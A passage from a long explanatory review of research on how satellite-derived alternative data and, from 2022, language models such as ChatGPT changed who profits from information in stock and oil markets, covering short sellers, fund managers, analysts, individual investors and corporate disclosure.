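Short sellers appear to have used the data. In the five trading days before bad results, the number of borrowed shares rose sharply at retailers whose car parks had emptied. To separate the effect of the data from general trends, Katona and colleagues compared each retailer with competitors of similar size that RS Metrics did not cover, before and after coverage began. After the data went on sale, a one-standard-deviation rise in short selling before the results predicted a return 2.4 percentage points lower at the covered retailers than at the competitors.

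Individual investors traded in the opposite direction, buying more shares than they sold in the retailers that were about to report bad news. Over these years, individuals' trades in the competitors' shares became better predictors of results, but their trades in the retailers with satellite coverage did not. Individuals could not simply copy the short sellers, because the public sees figures on short positions only twice a month and after a delay. Since researchers cannot directly observe who places an order, Katona and colleagues identified individuals' trades by their prices, which often include a fraction of a cent. In one experiment, this method missed 65% of such trades. They reached the same result when they classified purchases and sales differently and when they left out the shares for which the method works worst.

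Trading also became more expensive. The effective spread, which measures what traders pay to trade, rose by 19% of its average in the weeks before results, and price impact rose by 29%. The increases were largest for smaller, younger and more volatile retailers. This fits the earlier worked example, in which outsiders acquire an estimate in a market where nobody had been trading on private knowledge.

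Katona and colleagues measured the price change from ten trading days before the results to one day after them, and calculated how much of it had happened by two days before the results. If a share falls by 6% over the whole period and by 1.5% in the early part, the figure is 25%. On average, the figure did not change detectably after coverage began, so there is no sign that noise traders at first got more accurate prices in return. The figure rose only about three years later, when more investors were using alternative data. Until then, data buyers had an advantage because other investors could not learn the same information from the price.

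### Whose advantage shrank

Zhu (2019), in *Big Data as a Governance Mechanism*, reached a more favourable conclusion with similar data. She used satellite images and records of online purchases, and compared companies that sell to consumers with related companies that do not. When the data became available, share prices contained more information about future earnings. Managers profited less from trading their own companies' shares, and their companies invested and divested more efficiently. In her 2018 thesis, Zhu says managers' trading profits fell because share prices reflected their knowledge of earnings sooner.

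The two studies mostly measure different advantages. Zhu compares managers with the market, while Katona and colleagues compare investors who have the data with those who do not. Data can shrink managers' advantage while giving hedge funds a new one. Hedge funds may push the price down before a manager can sell ahead of bad news, but individuals who bought from those funds still lose money.

The studies differ on how quickly prices became more accurate. Zhu's measure links a share's current return to its later earnings, whereas Katona and colleagues look at the last days before results. Zhu also had purchase records, which probably track sales more closely than parked cars do. The gain may also have taken several years to appear. A later study by Bonelli and Foucault, which follows retailers until 2021 instead of 2017, found that prices moved less on earnings news after satellite coverage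 began.

Publishing the data for free might not have helped individual investors much. Zhu told Knowledge at Wharton that the raw data are messy and hard to understand, and that many individual investors do not trade on earnings figures even when they have them. In Blankespoor and colleagues' terms, free publication would reduce the costs of awareness and acquisition but not the cost of integration.

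### Oil tanks under cloud

In all the studies of retailers, the vendors chose which companies to cover, and they may have picked ones that investors were already watching more closely. Mukherjee, Panayotov and Shon (2019), in *Eye in the sky*, solved this problem for the oil market by using the weather.

Many oil tanks have roofs that float on the oil, so the roof sinks as the tank empties. The tank's wall then casts a shadow on the roof inside, as well as one on the ground outside. When the tank is full there is almost no inner shadow, and when it is empty the two shadows are equally wide. The full share of the tank is therefore

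$$1 - \frac{\text{width of inner shadow}}{\text{width of outer shadow}}$$

An oil tank whose satellite image shows a 5-metre inner shadow and a 20-metre outer shadow is three-quarters full. This method of measuring oil stocks fails when clouds hide the shadows, and cloud cover is unrelated to the oil market.

The US government surveys oil stocks every Friday and publishes the total the following Wednesday. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded the cloud cover over ten storage hubs, which hold about a third of US stocks, and counted a week as cloudy if no day offered a reasonably clear view. From 2014 to 2018, the announcement of an unexpected one-standard-deviation rise in stocks lowered the oil price by 0.51% to 0.55% after cloudy weeks, but by only 0.05% to 0.10% after clear weeks, a fall too small to distinguish from zero.

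Between 2007 and 2011, when few traders had satellite estimates, the oil price reacted to official announcements about as strongly after clear weeks as after cloudy ones. Estimates from Orbital Insight, a rival of RS Metrics that also tracks oil, had an average error of 5.7%, and the error was almost ten percentage points higher when skies over the hubs were fully cloudy than when they were clear. These cloud comparisons are the strongest evidence that prices can reflect information from satellite data before an official announcement.

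Satellite images probably work better for tracking oil stocks than shop sales. Shadows measure the oil in a tank directly, while parked cars only hint at what shoppers spend. The oil market is also large enough for many funds to compete in. Still, vendors' estimates can differ widely. In 2017 Ursa, which uses radar that penetrates clouds, put China's crude stocks at 827 million barrels, while Orbital Insight put them at 639 million, according to Fortune (2017). China also keeps some of its oil underground, where neither vendor can see it.

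The oil study does not show who lost money to traders with earlier information. If the price had already adjusted by Wednesday, some traders who had the satellite estimate had sold to others who did not. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that expensive estimates could give only a few people advance economic news, which would raise new questions of fairness.

### Professional stock pickers

Some professional investors lost ground as well as ordinary savers. Bonelli and Foucault (2024), in *Displaced by Big Data*, studied about 4,000 actively managed mutual funds, which pool investors' money and choose shares for them. They scored each fund on each share by taking the share's weight in the fund minus its weight in the market, and multiplying this by how far the share then beat the return its general market risk would predict. For example, if a retailer makes up 1% of the market and 3% of a fund,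 and its shares beat that prediction by 10% over the next year, the fund's score is 0.2 percentage points.

The average score was zero, with a standard deviation of 0.36 points. After satellite data on a retailer went on sale, funds' one-year scores on its shares fell by 0.11 points compared with other shares, starting about a year later. The fall was more than twice as large for the funds that had previously been best at picking that retailer. It was also larger for funds that specialised in retail and for funds near the retailer's stores or headquarters.

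Bonelli and Foucault's explanation is that the price came to include what these experts knew. Like the finance chief's friend in the retailer example, a fund manager who has followed a retailer for 20 years would then earn less from judgment that is as good as ever, because other funds have already traded on car counts. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), they found a much weaker effect on funds that resemble quantitative funds, which rely on statistical analysis and can use the data themselves. Researchers cannot see which funds bought the car counts, so they use indirect signs like this resemblance to tell experts from data users.

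Experts moved out of retailers' shares once satellite coverage began. The number of funds holding a covered retailer's shares fell by about 20%, while the number holding shares of similar companies without coverage rose by 10%. Analysts seem to have made similar moves. Bonelli and Foucault cite research by Grennan and Michaely, who found that analysts following the shares most discussed on social media tended to switch to less discussed ones or leave the profession. Kang found that investors who learn about retailers by taking part in loans to them also profit less from this knowledge once satellite data are available.

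For shares that vendors cover, some of the advantage passed from one group of professionals to another. Savers in a traditional mutual fund may lose, because the fund's research earns less and its trades may cost more.

### How companies behave when investors can count their customers

Companies also changed what they told investors. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Big Data Availability and Asymmetric Voluntary Disclosures*, found that retailers issued about 17.5% fewer forecasts of their own results after satellite data became available. Nearly all of the decline was in forecasts of good news.

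In their example, investors expect a company to earn $2 a share, but its managers know that it will probably earn $3. Managers hate to miss their own forecasts, so they publish a forecast of $2.70, leaving a margin of 30 cents. If satellite images raise investors' expectations to $2.80, a forecast of $2.70 is no longer good news and a higher one leaves too little margin, so the managers publish no forecast. When the company will probably earn only $1, satellite data may lower expectations from $2 to $1.20. That is still too high for managers who want to beat expectations, so they publish a forecast of $0.70, as they would have done without the satellite data.

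When managers stop publishing forecasts of good news because investors who buy data such as car counts have already priced most of it in, other investors lose a free source of information.

Liu and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Blankespoor and others that used card payments to estimate retailers' sales in real time. Managers tended to withhold bad news early in the quarter, but less so later. An investor with card records can therefore learn of weak sales when managers are least likely to disclose them.

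Closer monitoring may also benefit shareholders who never see the data. Qiu, Shu and Wang (2021), in *Dividend Policy in the Era of Big Data*, studied 142 US retailers and found that the share of earnings they paid out as dividends rose by 11 percentage points after satellite coverage began. The increase came mainly from companies with poor investment opportunities, which cut investment, but not research and development, to pay for it. According to Qiu and colleagues, shareholders with better information can press managers to hand over money they would otherwise waste. For example, the hedge fund D.E. Shaw used two years of car counts to argue that the home-improvement chain Lowe's was attracting too few customers compared with Home Depot.

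The companies' behaviour supports Zhu's view that outside data discipline managers. As in the trading studies, vendors chose when to cover each company, so some unobserved change in the companies could explain part of the result. Qiu and colleagues found no sign that retailers with coverage had been changing differently from other retailers before coverage began.

### Quick signals and slow analysis

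Grossman and Stiglitz's model predicts that cheaper research makes prices more accurate. But its traders all receive the same information at the same moment, whereas real analysis takes time. In *Data abundance and asset price informativeness*, Dugast and Foucault (2018) asked what happens when rough information arrives before careful information and becomes much cheaper.

In their model, traders can buy a raw signal immediately or wait for a processed one. The raw signal is genuine with some probability and otherwise pure noise, and the processed signal reveals which. The raw signal might be a program's reading of a news report, and the processed one an analyst's study of the company's accounts.

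The retailer's share, worth $110 or $90 and trading at $100, shows how the program's cheap signal can displace the analyst's careful one. Suppose the program gives a buy signal, and its signals are genuine 80% of the time. If nobody trades on it, the price is still $100 when the analyst finishes a week later. The analyst earns $10 a share if the signal was genuine and nothing if it was noise, or $8 on average.

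If the program is cheap and many traders use it, the price goes to $108 at once, since there is an 80% chance that the share is worth $110 and a 20% chance that it is worth $100 on average. An analyst who confirms the signal then earns only $2 a share, while one who discovers that it was noise can sell at $108 and earn $8 on average. Across both cases, the analyst earns an average of $3.20 a share. If the analysis costs the equivalent of $5 a share, it is no longer worth doing, although it was before the program became cheap.

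Cheaper data have therefore made the price more accurate in the short run but less accurate in the long run. With the analyst at work, the price eventually removes 80% of the uncertainty about the share's value. Without the analyst, it removes 64% a week sooner, but no more after that.

The result depends on the raw signal being fairly reliable. If it is genuine only 30% of the time, traders who use it move the price to $103, and the analyst's average gain rises from $3 to $4.20 because there are more mistakes to correct. In the 2017 version of their paper, Dugast and Foucault give a real example of such a mistake from April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell 1.45% before recovering within three minutes.

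Evidence for the theory is mixed. Dugast and Foucault cite Brian Weller's finding that share prices contain less information about future earnings where trading algorithms are more active. The mutual funds also moved out of retailers with satellite coverage, which looks like cheap data displacing careful analysis. But Bonelli and Foucault found that the prices of those shares became more informative, whereas crowding out would make them less informative in the long run.

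Dugast and Foucault themselves reached a different result in *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (2024), which models traders who search data for patterns that predict a share's value and don't have to wait for a better signal. In this model, more data always make prices more informative, because the traders who find the best patterns trade more heavily on them. More data can still lower fund managers' average performance. In a 2021 draft, they attributed this to lower profits from informed trading for everyone except the best-informed traders.

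### Next quarter or the next decade

Alternative data mostly concern the near future. Counting the cars outside a retailer's stores helps to forecast this quarter's sales but gives little idea of whether the retailer will survive online competition over the next ten years. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2024), in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, worked out how this affects people who make both short-term and long-term forecasts.

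A forecaster has limited attention to divide between the short term and the long term. Alternative data make it easier to learn about the short term, so an hour spent on next quarter's earnings now yields more than it used to, while an hour spent on earnings five years away yields the same. Forecasters therefore do best to move hours to the short term. Their short-term forecasts improve and their long-term forecasts get worse, even though just as much information about the long term is available. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard found this pattern in equity analysts' forecasts.

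In Hirshleifer's terms, a better forecast of next quarter's earnings is mostly foreknowledge, and society gains little from it. Long-term forecasts do more to guide where money goes. Social Science International's *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?* gives climate risk as an example, since capital leaves exposed industries quickly only if prices reflect the risk accurately. *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment* finds that companies with long-term projects invest more when investors have better long-term information.

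Katona and colleagues cite work by Chang and Da, who found that some big data sets predict companies' performance over long periods, so the data may be useful for more than short-term forecasts.

### Data about other people's orders

Traders can also use computing power to study each other. *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2019) models investors who choose between data on a company's future earnings and data on the orders of people who trade for reasons unrelated to those earnings. The order data contain no information about the company itself, but they can help investors infer its value from its share price.

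In the earlier example of Kyle's model, the price rises by $0.0005 for every share ordered, and the insider orders 1,000 shares for every dollar by which the share is underpriced. Net orders of 15,000 shares raise the price from $100 to $107.50. A trader who learns from a broker that 10,000 of these shares were for savings plans can work out that the insider ordered the other 5,000, so the share is worth $105 and the trader should sell. If the trader instead learns that none of the orders came from noise traders, the insider ordered all 15,000, the share is worth $115, and the trader should buy.

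Farboodi and Veldkamp predict that investors' use of the two kinds of data changes in three phases as technology improves:

1. When technology is poor, investors study companies. Few trades carry information, so there is little to gain from telling informed orders from uninformed ones.
2. As technology improves, prices contain more information, and it pays to strip out the noise. Investors who do so trade on what they extract, which puts still more information into the price and makes data on orders more valuable again.
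3. When technology is advanced, so many investors extract the same information that the gain from joining them falls. From then on, both kinds of data grow in step.

In the model, prices do not become less informative during the second phase, even though investors turn away from studying companies, because the average investor learns more from the price than before and trades on it. These investors are spreading facts that someone else found, so an accurate price in this phase is not evidence that investors are finding out more about companies.

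Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that liquidity may not keep improving either, even with many traders looking for noise orders. Those traders are willing to take the other side of the orders, which should make trading cheaper. But an investor who buys a share today will have to sell it later, at a price that will respond to what future traders discover. Better data in the future therefore make the share riskier to hold now, so investors demand a larger discount to absorb each sale.

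### Why the data go to large companies

Data on a small company costs roughly as much as data on a large one, but a trader earns more from it where larger orders can go unnoticed. In the earlier example with a 90% reliable estimate and no insider, a single outsider makes about $47,400 a quarter from a retailer with heavy noise trading. If a smaller retailer has a tenth as much noise trading, the same estimate earns about $4,700. At a price of $5,000 per company, six outsiders would buy the estimate for the large retailer, and nobody would buy it for the small one.

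Dugast and Foucault report that Bai, Philippon and Savov found prices had become more informative for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, but less informative for listed US companies as a whole. Bai and colleagues thought the decline came from changes in the kinds of companies that list on stock exchanges. Farboodi, Veldkamp and two colleagues later separated such changes from changes in how much data investors process, and found that investors had increased their data processing mainly for large, fast-growing companies.

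Bonelli and Foucault likewise note that vendors tend to cover large companies, and they expect experts to concentrate on the rest. An investor in small companies would then face fewer rivals with satellite data but trade at less informative prices. Katona and colleagues' results suggest that satellite coverage may not help this investor, since trading costs rose most in the shares of the smaller retailers in their sample once coverage began.

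## 2022 to 2026: Language models that read public information for investors

Satellite car counts cost a fund hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Company filings, press releases and transcripts of earnings calls (in which managers discuss results with analysts) cost almost nothing to obtain, but reading them takes time and skill. On November 30, 2022, the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word. Anyone could now ask it what a document meant for a company's shares. Researchers have since studied whether such chatbots helped individual investors catch up with professionals or helped the professionals more.

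### From a headline to a trade

In an early demonstration, *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) told GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to act as a financial expert and decide whether a headline was good or bad for a company's share price in the short term. The model answered yes (good), no (bad) or unknown and gave a one-sentence reason. They scored the answers 1, −1 and 0, then simulated buying the shares with positive scores and short selling those with negative ones. The 2025 version of the paper covers about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024.

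One headline from December 2023 reported that the health insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a big buyback of its own shares. A commercial news-scoring tool rated this as good news for Humana. GPT-4 rated it as bad news because Humana's shareholders could lose the premium a bidder would have paid. To rate the headline correctly, a reader has to notice that the buyback is Cigna's and know that a target's shares usually fall when the bidder withdraws.

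When news came out while the market was closed, shares with positive GPT-4 scores opened 1.27% higher on average and shares with negative scores opened 1.79% lower. A portfolio that captured these moves would have gained on 93% of days. Investors could have earned those gains only by seeing the headlines early, because prices had already moved by the opening. The 93% figure shows only that GPT-4 interpreted news much as the market did.

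An ordinary trader could profit only from the later drift, as prices kept moving in the same direction for up to two days. Trading from the opening to the close earned 0.34% a day before costs and made money on 58% of days. About three-quarters of that return came from bad news, and the drift was more than five times as large for small companies as for others.

Trading costs would have taken much of this. The strategy's daily trades came to nearly twice the value of its portfolio. If buying and later selling a share costs 0.1% of its value, the strategy pays about 0.19% a day. At 0.2%, it pays 0.38%, which is more than it earns. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the pattern. Individual investors could get the same reading of the news from the same chatbot, but their trading costs would be too high for them to profit from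 it.

The drift also varied by topic. Prices adjusted at once after earnings reports and clinical trial results. After announcements of dividends, healthcare conference presentations and insiders' share transactions, they drifted by 0.22% to 0.34% in the direction GPT-4 had indicated. Less advanced models such as GPT-3.5 found the drift less reliably than GPT-4, and strategies that used the most basic ones, such as GPT-1 and GPT-2, lost money. Lopez-Lira and Tang take this as a sign that many investors also lack the reasoning that harder news requires.

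Traders had used software to score news for years, but the better methods needed statistical expertise and many past headlines matched with returns. Such data were scarcer for news released during trading hours. On that news, a system retrained every month on past returns had a Sharpe ratio of 1.71, while GPT-4 had a ratio of 2.63 without any training on returns. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much the return varies.

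### What happens to returns as use spreads

Lopez-Lira and Tang explain the drift with a model in which some traders understand news immediately and others understand only part of it until later. The price just after the news is a weighted average of the two groups' valuations. Suppose news raises the value of a $100 share to $105. The first group, which carries half the weight, sees this, while the second at first thinks the share is worth $101. The price goes to $103, and an investor whose language model reads the news correctly can make $2 a share as the second group catches up.

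If half of the inattentive traders start using the same language model, the price goes straight to $104 and the gain falls to $1. If they all do, the gain falls to zero. So as more people read the news correctly, the profit shrinks and prices become more accurate. In the full model some profit remains, because noise traders can push the price the wrong way before it corrects, which makes the trade risky.

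The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. The authors call this suggestive evidence that language models made the market more efficient. The later declines fit this explanation better than the first and largest one, between 2021 and 2022. ChatGPT was available for only one month of 2022 and GPT-4 was not available at all, although professionals could already use some earlier models. The 2021 figure also covers only three months.

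### Look-ahead bias

All of these results would be invalid if GPT-4's training data had included the outcomes. Language models learn from news articles, which report share prices and company failures. A model trained on text up to 2024, asked to judge a 2021 headline about a retailer that later went bankrupt, may answer "bad" because that text reported the bankruptcy. This error, called look-ahead bias, means the test measures memory instead of foresight.

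A model can appear skilled by memorizing very little. If it had memorized whether the strategy gained or lost on 16% of days and guessed at random on the rest, it would be right on 58% of days, which matches GPT-4's record on the drift.

The usual protection is to test a model only on events after its training text ends. GPT-4's text ended in September 2021, and the headlines begin the following month. Lopez-Lira and Tang used a version of the model that received no updates. They also compared GPT-4 with the earlier GPT-3.5 over time and found that GPT-4 did better in the later part of the sample. They would have expected the opposite if later news had leaked into its training. They warn that results for Llama 2, a model from the US company Meta, may be overstated because its training text runs a year later.

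Clean tests lag behind the technology because they use only news published after a model's training text ends. Researchers could test GPT-4 on 32 months of headlines, but a model trained on text up to last month can be tested on only one month. Most clean published tests therefore concern models that were several generations old by late 2026. Studies of what investors did after ChatGPT's release need this protection less, because a model could not have remembered later events when the trades were made.

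### Individual investors after ChatGPT

The most direct evidence that the gap narrowed comes from individual investors' trades. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study in which Xiumin Martin of Washington University in St. Louis and three colleagues had ChatGPT rate the tone of 19 years of earnings calls, whose transcripts average about 7,000 words, and checked whether investors traded in the same direction as the ratings.

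Short sellers' trades matched the ratings long before ChatGPT existed, presumably because short sellers, unlike individuals, had their own software. After the release, individuals' trades moved into line with the ratings almost at once. The match nearly disappeared whenever ChatGPT was out of service, so another change in late 2022 is unlikely to explain it. *AI (ChatGPT) Democratization and Trading Inequality* (Renmin Business School, 2025) reports that short sellers' trades matched the ratings less closely after the release than before.

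Trading in line with an AI's reading of an earnings call does not guarantee a profit. If the share price has already adjusted to the call, as it did after the earnings headlines that GPT-4 read, an individual who buys on good news pays a fair price and earns nothing extra. The benefit is that individuals make fewer mistakes, such as buying heavily just before bad results, as they did with shares of retailers covered by satellite data.

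*When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*, from the University at Buffalo School of Management, reports a study by Toghrul Aghbabali, Kee Chung and Sahn-Wook Huh. They measured how well an AI system could turn each company's disclosures into useful insight for a nonexpert. Companies with long and complex filings tended to score highest. After ChatGPT's release, trading costs and signs of informed trading declined at the high-scoring companies, and their short-term returns became steadier. The effect was stronger for good news than for bad news, which investors tend to act on without much analysis.

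This would be expected if ordinary investors could suddenly understand documents that only professionals previously understood. But the study infers informed trading from market data, and earlier research on prosecuted insiders found that such signals can move in the wrong direction. A fall in these signals could also mean that professionals had started to hide their trades better.

AI summaries can help all investors without narrowing the gap between sophisticated investors and others. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* summarises two surveys in which Alex Kim and colleagues gave people AI summaries of earnings calls suited to their level of expertise. Compared with reading the raw transcript, the summaries improved forecasts of next year's earnings by 18% for sophisticated investors and 7% for the others.

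The effect of chatbots on markets also depends on what people use them for. Peng and co-authors compared AI-written posts on two investment sites between 2022 and 2024. On Seeking Alpha, which selects and edits its articles, writers used AI to work through information that was hard to process, and their posts helped make prices more accurate. On the Reddit forum WallStreetBets, which has no such filter, people used AI when individual investors were already buying heavily, and their posts increased noise trading.

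The CUHK Business School in Hong Kong reports that chatbots' answers about shares mostly reflect the market's existing mood. It also found that people ask most about a share when its bid-ask spread is widening and some traders are better informed than others. People therefore tend to ask when an uninformed order is most likely to lose money.

### Hedge funds and other institutions

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generative AI and Asset Management* that hedge funds profited from the new tools. No fund publishes how it uses AI, so they inferred it from the quarterly reports in which large US investment managers list their shareholdings. They asked ChatGPT 14 questions about each company's latest earnings call, such as whether the company expected revenue to rise in the next quarter. They then measured how much more of a fund's buying and selling they could explain by adding ChatGPT's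 answers to standard information, including company size, profitability and analysts' recommendations. They call this extra share the fund's reliance on AI.

Adding 14 variables will raise the explained share even if they are irrelevant. If a fund changes 50 holdings in a quarter, 14 columns of random numbers would raise it by nearly 0.3 on average, compared with an average reliance of 0.26 in the sample. Sheng and colleagues therefore count a fund as an adopter only if the improvement is too large to be chance. About 3% of funds passed this test before 2021. After allowing for false positives, they estimate that 21% of hedge funds had adopted AI in 2022, more than 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. Their 2025 survey of 45 funds gave a similar timeline.

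Once the new models were available, hedge funds at the 75th percentile of reliance on generative AI earned 2% to 4% a year more, after adjusting for risk, than those at the 25th percentile. An earlier abstract of *Generative AI and Asset Management* gave the difference as 3% to 5%. Other investment companies, such as mutual fund managers, also used AI more, but their unadjusted returns fell as they did so, and there was only weak evidence of a gain after adjusting for risk.

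The gains went to large, old and active hedge funds. Funds that had advertised jobs requiring AI skills before ChatGPT existed earned 1.32% a quarter from the same increase in reliance on AI that earned other funds 0.25%. Information about individual companies' plans, such as hiring and investment, helped most, while answers about the wider economy helped little. These results suggest that a chatbot anyone can pay to use is worth more to a firm that already has data and engineers.

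The reports of holdings leave out short positions and trades that begin and end within a quarter. A manager who reads earnings calls carefully without a chatbot might also be mistaken for an adopter, although the sudden rise in 2022 makes this unlikely in most cases. The reliance measure also tends to be higher for funds that trade few different stocks, because 14 variables easily fit a short list, and concentrated portfolios may have done well after 2022 for other reasons. Reliance did not predict returns in earlier years, which weakens this objection but does not rule it out.

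The prices of shares held mainly by high-reliance hedge funds responded more strongly to earnings news on the day and drifted less over the next three months, so they reflected the news sooner. But in 2022 the same shares had wider bid-ask spreads, and the difference was seven times as large on earnings days as on other days. By 2024, when most hedge funds were using AI, the difference had disappeared. If anything, spreads that year were narrower for shares that these funds traded heavily.

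### When the tool disappears

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, compared trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. This avoids comparing funds that use AI with funds that don't, which probably differ in many other ways. An outage affects every user at once and has nothing to do with the day's news. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, the study covers eight outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, which lasted about two hours on average.

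Trading volume fell during the outages. Two articles from the researchers' university give different figures for the decline. Chong reports roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports 6%. Either figure is large for a product less than a year old. The decline began about 30 minutes after a failure, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to read and think before trading, not to place orders. It was sharper for companies that had just released news.

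Cheng and colleagues also found that during ChatGPT outages, prices varied less and moved less for each trade, which is what happens when informed traders leave. Volume fell more among institutions than among individuals, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT increased institutions' advantage. In the longer run, share prices contained more information about companies whose trading depended more on ChatGPT. The 2024 version of the paper identified those companies by how much their trading fell during outages.

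The fall in volume measures how much people use ChatGPT, not who profits from it. Institutions may have stopped trading because they depended on it more, while individuals who understood the news poorly may have kept trading. Individuals might also lose less money during an outage if the best-informed traders have temporarily left.

A longer interruption began on March 31, 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT for violating data protection laws. The ban lasted about four weeks. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies and could still use the service. This is a stronger design than a before-and-after comparison because both groups were following the same news. Software that detects AI-written text confirmed that the Italians were using AI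 less.

Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked AI-written. Bid-ask spreads widened, and share prices reacted more strongly when companies published their earnings, which implies that investors had learned less beforehand. The ban also harmed some companies directly. In the 2023 working paper *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu and colleagues found that Italian companies more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse than less exposed ones. Spreads may therefore have widened partly because investors had doubts about the companies themselves.

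### Why the findings point in different directions

| Study | Investors | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koziatek on Martin's study | Individuals and short sellers | Before and after ChatGPT, and during outages | Individuals' trades came to match AI readings of earnings calls |
| UB School of Management | The whole market | Companies with filings that AI explains well or badly | Less informed trading and lower costs where AI explains well |
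| Sheng and colleagues | Hedge funds and other managers | Funds with high and low reliance, 2016 to 2024 | Higher returns for hedge funds only; spreads first wider, then not |
| Cheng and colleagues | The whole market | Eight outages in 2023 | Less trading and less price impact without ChatGPT |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | Italian and foreign analysts | Italy's ban in 2023 | Fewer and poorer forecasts and wider spreads without ChatGPT |

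The results from the ChatGPT outages and the ban seem to conflict. During the outages, the market behaved as if fewer informed traders were present, while the ban made trading more expensive. The length of the interruption can explain the difference. During a two-hour outage, some informed traders stop trading, but everyone can still read the research analysts published the day before. During a four-week ban, analysts also publish less, so uninformed investors know less and anyone who can still interpret the news has a larger advantage. ChatGPT can thus help informed traders in the short run and help everyone else through better published analysis.

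Results also depend on the period studied. Blankespoor and colleagues predicted that trading would be most expensive when only some investors could process information easily. Consistent with this, Sheng and colleagues found that spreads widened when a fifth of hedge funds used AI and returned to normal when more than half did. They found no effect when they pooled the years 2022 to 2024.

Hedge funds may still be profiting despite narrower spreads, because their returns can also come from trades with slower institutions that hold shares for months. The estimates of hedge funds' extra returns combine all quarters since mid-2022, so they cannot show whether the gains are shrinking. The headline strategy's declining returns suggest that the simplest uses of AI soon stop being profitable. Funds that combine a chatbot with their own data and staff may keep their advantage longer.

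Together, the studies suggest that individual investors understand company news better than they did in 2021, and that the largest measurable profits have gone to well-equipped hedge funds. Both can be true because individuals mostly caught up with interpretations of the news that prices already reflected, so they were not competing with hedge funds for the same gain.

### Analysts with AI assistants

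Individual investors also depend on reports by brokerage analysts. In December 2023 FactSet, which sells financial data to analysts, launched Mercury, an AI system that answers questions in plain language from FactSet's databases and draws charts. Existing subscribers got it at no extra cost. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) compares reports that cited FactSet with reports that did not, before and after the launch. The sample contains 46,853 report-company pairs from 413 analyst teams.

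The reports drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods than before, relative to other reports, and they came out sooner after earnings announcements. But their forecasts became less accurate than those of other analysts, by 0.157 standard deviations. If analysts' errors for a retailer have a standard deviation of 10 cents a share, the forecast would be about 1.6 cents further from the truth. Investors also traded 21% less in response to the reports.

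An earlier version by Xue and colleagues reported a much larger rise in forecast errors, 59%, and larger gains in richness. The 2026 version shows that the loss of accuracy is concentrated among analysts who follow many companies, work in small teams or revise several forecasts on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads showed little or no loss.

Their explanation is that Mercury finds more evidence than a busy person can reconcile. Reports written after the launch contained more conflicting signals about earnings, and reports with more conflict had less accurate forecasts. A statistical program that received the same signals, along with company accounts and recent forecasts, did not lose accuracy. The information was therefore probably as good as before, but people had too little attention to process it. This agrees with Liu and Liu's argument that AI shifts the effort of processing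 from finding information to integrating it.

Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not who used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50% after Mercury's launch, and the analysts who switched to FactSet may have differed from those who didn't. Reports that cited other data vendors showed no similar changes, so a general trend is an unlikely cause.

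*AI-powered Analysts* reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy. Analysts at brokerages that had invested more in AI issued more accurate forecasts, partly because AI reduced the effects of fatigue and optimism. The findings may differ because a brokerage that builds AI into its work can use it to check a tired analyst's forecast, whereas a search tool gives the analyst more to read. Brokerages that invest heavily in AI may also be better run in other ways.

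In *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, Li, Tu and Zhou (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict earnings from companies' press releases without an analyst's help. They found it significantly less accurate than human analysts and traced the gap to the way it processes text and numbers. Models have improved greatly since then, so the size of the gap is out of date. In a survey that Xue and colleagues cite, only 9% of analysts reported that AI improved their forecasts, and 55% worried about its accuracy or bias.

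### When everyone uses the same reader

FactSet's competitors soon offered similar tools. Bloomberg, whose terminals most large brokerages use, introduced AI summaries of earnings calls in early 2024. In April 2025 it added a system that answers questions using millions of company documents. Many investors who once read the transcripts now start with the same short summaries.

Summaries save time, but they determine which parts of an earnings call most people notice. If a summary leaves out a warning about a supplier, an investor who reads the whole transcript has an advantage that did not exist when everyone read it. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that the reward for careful reading may grow as fewer people do it.

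Investors' opinions appear to converge when they use ChatGPT. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, uses outages of the service as a test and finds that investors disagreed more about a share when it was down. A common factor normally explained about 21% of the variation across shares in the same industry, but only 14% during outages. He interprets the coordinated trading as a shared overreaction. The Buffalo researchers likewise found that individuals' orders became more one-sided after ChatGPT's release. They took this as a sign that more people understood the same disclosures, but a shared mistake would produce the same pattern.

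*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models both effects. Each new user brings better information to the market, but users of the same system make the same errors. Prices become more accurate as the first investors adopt language models and less accurate once too many have done so. Shared errors also made prices less accurate in the earlier example of ten outsiders who all used one AI system.

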